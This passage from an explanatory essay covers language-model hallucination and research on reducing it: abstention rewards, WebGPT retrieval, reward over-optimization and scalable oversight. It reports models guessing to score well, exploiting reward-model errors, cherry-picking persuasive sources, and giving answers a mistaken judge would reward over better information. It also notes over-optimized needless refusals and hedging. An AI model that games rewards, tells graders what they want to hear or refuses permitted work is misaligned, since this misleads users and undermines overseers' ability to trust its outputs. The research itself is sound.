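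The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that RLHF as OpenAI practiced it in 2022 reduced hallucination. It is less damaging to Schulman's proposal, which called for a reward that penalizes fabrication more heavily than a ranking can. Later experiments have tested whether such a reward works.

### Tests that reward guessing

Meanwhile, many developers were rewarding models for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The threshold formula gives a threshold of zero for this exam, so a student should always guess. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it's unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher, and developers who choose models by such scores will choose it.

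This kind of scoring is common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. WildBench rates replies to real users' requests out of ten and gives partial credit, but its guidelines suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

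In May 2025, Kalai, the first author, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Kalai and his coauthors propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that they stop penalizing abstention, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the others.

Reinforcement learning with the same scoring has the same effect. Developers often train models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that this could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. In one of their problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. The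 researchers had deleted a detail needed to reach a single answer. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from zero to 75% on unanswerable mathematics problems. Although all the new training problems were mathematical, the rate also rose from 1% to 70% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell a little, and by as much as 10 percentage points on one small competition set. A specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to refuse. Because nobody can answer these questions, the results show that a model can learn to spot a defective question, which is easier than spotting a gap in its own memory.

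### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested memory gaps directly. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering pays above 50% confidence. For each question, their algorithm (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

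Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When wrong answers outnumber right ones, the group mean is negative, so "I don't know" has a positive advantage. Its advantage is negative when right answers are in the majority. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain only on questions it gets wrong more often than right, and nobody has to find out beforehand what it knows. If abstaining also lost a point, "I don't know" would get the same score as a made-up answer, and training could never favor it.

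The team compared this with several other kinds of training, including the two Schulman discussed. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had to answer from memory.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Behavior cloning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Behavior cloning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
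| RLHF | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs 1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs nothing | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

These results strongly support Schulman. Training the model to copy correct answers made it much more likely to answer wrongly, and it stopped abstaining altogether. Reinforcement learning with a suitable reward cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds while losing hardly any right ones, but with an unsuitable reward the model guessed every time. Ordinary RLHF helped on these questions, but across four question sets the RLHF model gave wrong answers slightly more often than the original model (57.8% against 53.1%).

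Abstaining can also come with a larger drop in right answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same method reduced wrong answers across the four sets from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Training with the three-way reward carried over to other subjects better than training on copied refusals did. On grade-school mathematics problems, which weren't part of this training, the Llama model trained with the reward got 84.6% right, up from 83.0%, and abstained on 2.7%. The version trained by behavior cloning to say "I don't know" abstained on 91.3%.

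Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time letting the model consult documents. With a reward of −0.5, the model should answer when it is more than 25% confident, and it answered 26.9% of questions wrongly and abstained on 15.4%. With a reward of 0, which raises the threshold to 50%, it answered 19.4% wrongly and abstained on 24.0%. With a reward of 0.5, which raises the threshold to 75%, the figures were 15.8% and 33.7%. The team preferred 0 because it gave the best overall score, but that score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably want a higher threshold.

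## Retrieval and the problems Schulman left open

A model trained to output "I don't know" makes fewer things up but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering, can supply the missing fact. Schulman spent about 13 minutes of the lecture on retrieval, going by the chapter list of the UC Berkeley EECS recording. According to The Decoder, his examples were OpenAI's research system WebGPT and a new browser plugin for ChatGPT.

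He had given his reasons in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A model that can search the web can answer questions about current events, or about technical details it never learned. Schulman didn't want to "pack all human knowledge into the weights of a neural net". But he doubted that a tiny model could rely on looking everything up, because models seem to get better at reasoning as they absorb more facts, and he had never seen anyone make that approach work.

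Retrieval also helps labelers. If an answer cites its sources, a labeler can check whether the cited passage supports a claim without first having to work out where the claim came from.

### How WebGPT worked

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the project in detail. Schulman was one of its four joint leaders. The team connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a new written summary of the question, its past actions and the part of the page in view, and replied with a single command. It had no other memory of what it had done. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Quoting saved the passage along with the page's title and domain.

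The model browsed until it issued a command to stop or reached a limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests. It then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands at first, so training began with behavior cloning. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, spending around 15 minutes on each, and the model learned to reproduce their commands and answers.

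This setup reduces the problem in Schulman's Han Solo example, where the labeler knows the film's title and the model doesn't. If the labeler has to look the title up and quote the page, the title is in the model's input when it learns to write the answer. Training on that answer teaches the model to take facts from a source instead of guessing. Labelers could still add facts they already knew, so some of the problem remains.

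The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. It asked labelers to judge whether claims were supported, not to research whether they were true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Labelers could also rate coherence, relevance and the trustworthiness of sources, but the team trained the reward model only on their overall verdict because the other ratings hardly improved it. On TalkRL, Schulman called this "frustrating", since a comparison that might take half an hour yielded one bit of information.

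The best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning. The behavior-cloned model researched and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring answer. Labelers preferred these answers to the behavior-cloned model's single-attempt answers 68% of the time. A version trained with PPO won the same comparison only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making many attempts helped because the system could visit more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. They also suspect that PPO exploited the reward model's errors more.

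A short calculation supports this suspicion. Picking the best of n answers changes the model's distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.2 for n = 64. The team stopped PPO training on the largest model at about 12. PPO had therefore moved much further from the behavior-cloned model and gained less. The disadvantage of the other method is that every question costs 64 times as much computing.

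### What looking things up achieved

Labelers preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that the comparisons had helped, because a model that only copied the demonstrators shouldn't be expected to get past 50%. However, such a model could also pass 50% by avoiding some of the demonstrators' occasional mistakes. In a separate test, new contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, even with the citations removed.

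Trivia questions give the clearest evidence that retrieval supplied missing facts. GPT-3, fine-tuned to give short answers, got 58.7% right from memory and 69.5% right when it could read WebGPT's output. On questions that didn't overlap with the training data, its score rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It outperformed GPT-3 on both measures but did not outperform people. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 had replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer, even when it should have abstained. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it sensibly warned of cuts and angry people. But it also quoted an unreliable source and said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

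Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT probably hallucinated less than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly because labelers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. The errors the researchers saw were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. WebGPT also tended to accept the premise of a question. In a small experiment with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the false belief, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones.

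Citations create a new problem, because labelers reward answers that have support, and a model can find support for many false claims. OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources that people find convincing, and said there were already signs of this. It also warned that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors.

AI assistants still cited sources unreliably in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists review about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. The newest 2026 models may do better.

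ChatGPT had browsing during its development, but OpenAI de-emphasized it. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Patel that the model's internal knowledge was so good that browsing wasn't the most interesting thing about it. He also thought fairly simple methods could greatly reduce blatant hallucination but not eliminate it. By January 2025 he had moved to Anthropic, and the abstract of his Stanford seminar with Zoph, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), still listed "maintaining factual accuracy" among the open problems.

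### Approval instead of truth

Schulman's complaint that RLHF rewards "what's convincing" applies even when labelers are careful. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) expected human judgments to take developers fairly far toward truthful models, but he saw signs of this approach breaking down in WebGPT, which he had helped lead. He proposed that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model could feasibly have known it. He thought the methods behind WebGPT could reach this target with better pretrained models, training on deliberately difficult questions, and some form of debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim.

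In July 2023, three months after the Berkeley lecture, Schulman returned to the subject at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of his talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. For factual accuracy, the first approximation is to treat the answer a labeler prefers as the true one. The reward model and reinforcement learning add more.

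*Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, credits Schulman with identifying three sources of error. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences fully, it may fit its training comparisons too closely, or the chatbot may be trained too hard against it. Fixing all three would not correct for labelers' own mistakes, because a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would still reward any falsehood that convinced them.

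According to Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Schulman said that optimizing the proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse". His examples of over-optimization in ChatGPT included wordiness, self-doubt, needless refusals and hedging.

He had already studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against the second model, and found that optimizing too far can lower the gold model's score. This method works well for studying errors in the later links of the chain, but it can't show what happens when people are fooled, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

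Schulman told Patel that a model trained with RLHF is trying to produce "something that people are going to like and judge as correct". He found this reassuring, since a model trained only to win approval for its text has little reason to do anything drastic. The same goal is much less reassuring for factual accuracy, especially if the model learns to distinguish what its judge wants from what its users want. It may then give the answer it expects a mistaken labeler to reward, even when it has better information.

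### Helping people judge

Schulman hoped that other AI models could help with the judging. This is one approach to scalable oversight, which aims to judge a model's work when people can no longer check it reliably on their own. He said that good practical versions didn't exist yet but were becoming necessary, because "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models".

On TalkRL, Schulman had described the version he and his colleagues were exploring, in which one model answers a question, a second points out flaws in the answer, and a person reads the critique before judging. The person still decides but no longer has to find every flaw. In his lecture, he gave the extreme case of a single mistake in 100 lines of code. If a critic points to the right line, the person can check that line instead of searching all 100.

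According to Interconnects, Schulman ended his ICML talk by recommending AI help for labelers, and he attributed part of RLHF's success to people finding it easier to compare good answers than to write them. That advantage shrinks as the work gets harder. Someone who can't write a proof may still recognize the better of two simple ones, but given two long proofs in an unfamiliar field, they may choose the one that looks more professional.

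It's also hard to find out whether the help works, because nobody has the right answers to the hardest tasks. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes a way around this. Researchers take an answer of unknown quality and add a flaw. The altered answer is very likely worse, so they can test whether a judge prefers the original without knowing how good the original was. Leike acknowledges that it's difficult to make the added flaws resemble the ones models produce naturally.

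A model can give useful criticism even if its own judgment is poor. It could be bad at picking the better of two research proposals and still identify a missing control experiment that changes an expert's mind. But a model with poor judgment could also lead people to abandon a correct verdict, so any test of this kind of help has to measure whether people judge better with it than without it.

### New knowledge and forecasts

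Schulman considered generating new knowledge the next important step for language models, according to The Decoder. He thought this goal conflicted with training on approval, because a correct theory or prediction can sound unconvincing at first. A labeler in 1910 might well have marked down an answer saying that the continents move. He wanted to explore how models could build theories that predict the future, and how to give them rules of reasoning.

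Progress since then has been greatest in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however odd the proof looks. Developers can use the result as a reward, without needing a labeler to judge whether the argument is convincing.

Even with Lean, people still have to judge whether a theorem is worth proving and whether its formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

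Many other fields have no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify an interpretation of Plato or decide which research proposal deserves funding. Training a model on such questions still depends on someone's approval, with all the problems Schulman described.

Forecasts do have a test, but the result comes late. Suppose a model gives an event a probability q, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the model's real estimate is p, its expected penalty is

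p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. A model that believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims certainty. This rule rewards calibration directly, and an unpopular forecast scores as well as a popular one if it turns out to be right. Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, but only if the model hasn't already read about the outcome.

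Having to wait for the outcome is a serious obstacle to scoring long-range forecasts. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that models might carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, and by 2026 they often could. In 2022 he had told TalkRL that AI would do most human jobs better than people in "five years or so", which nobody can score until about 2027.
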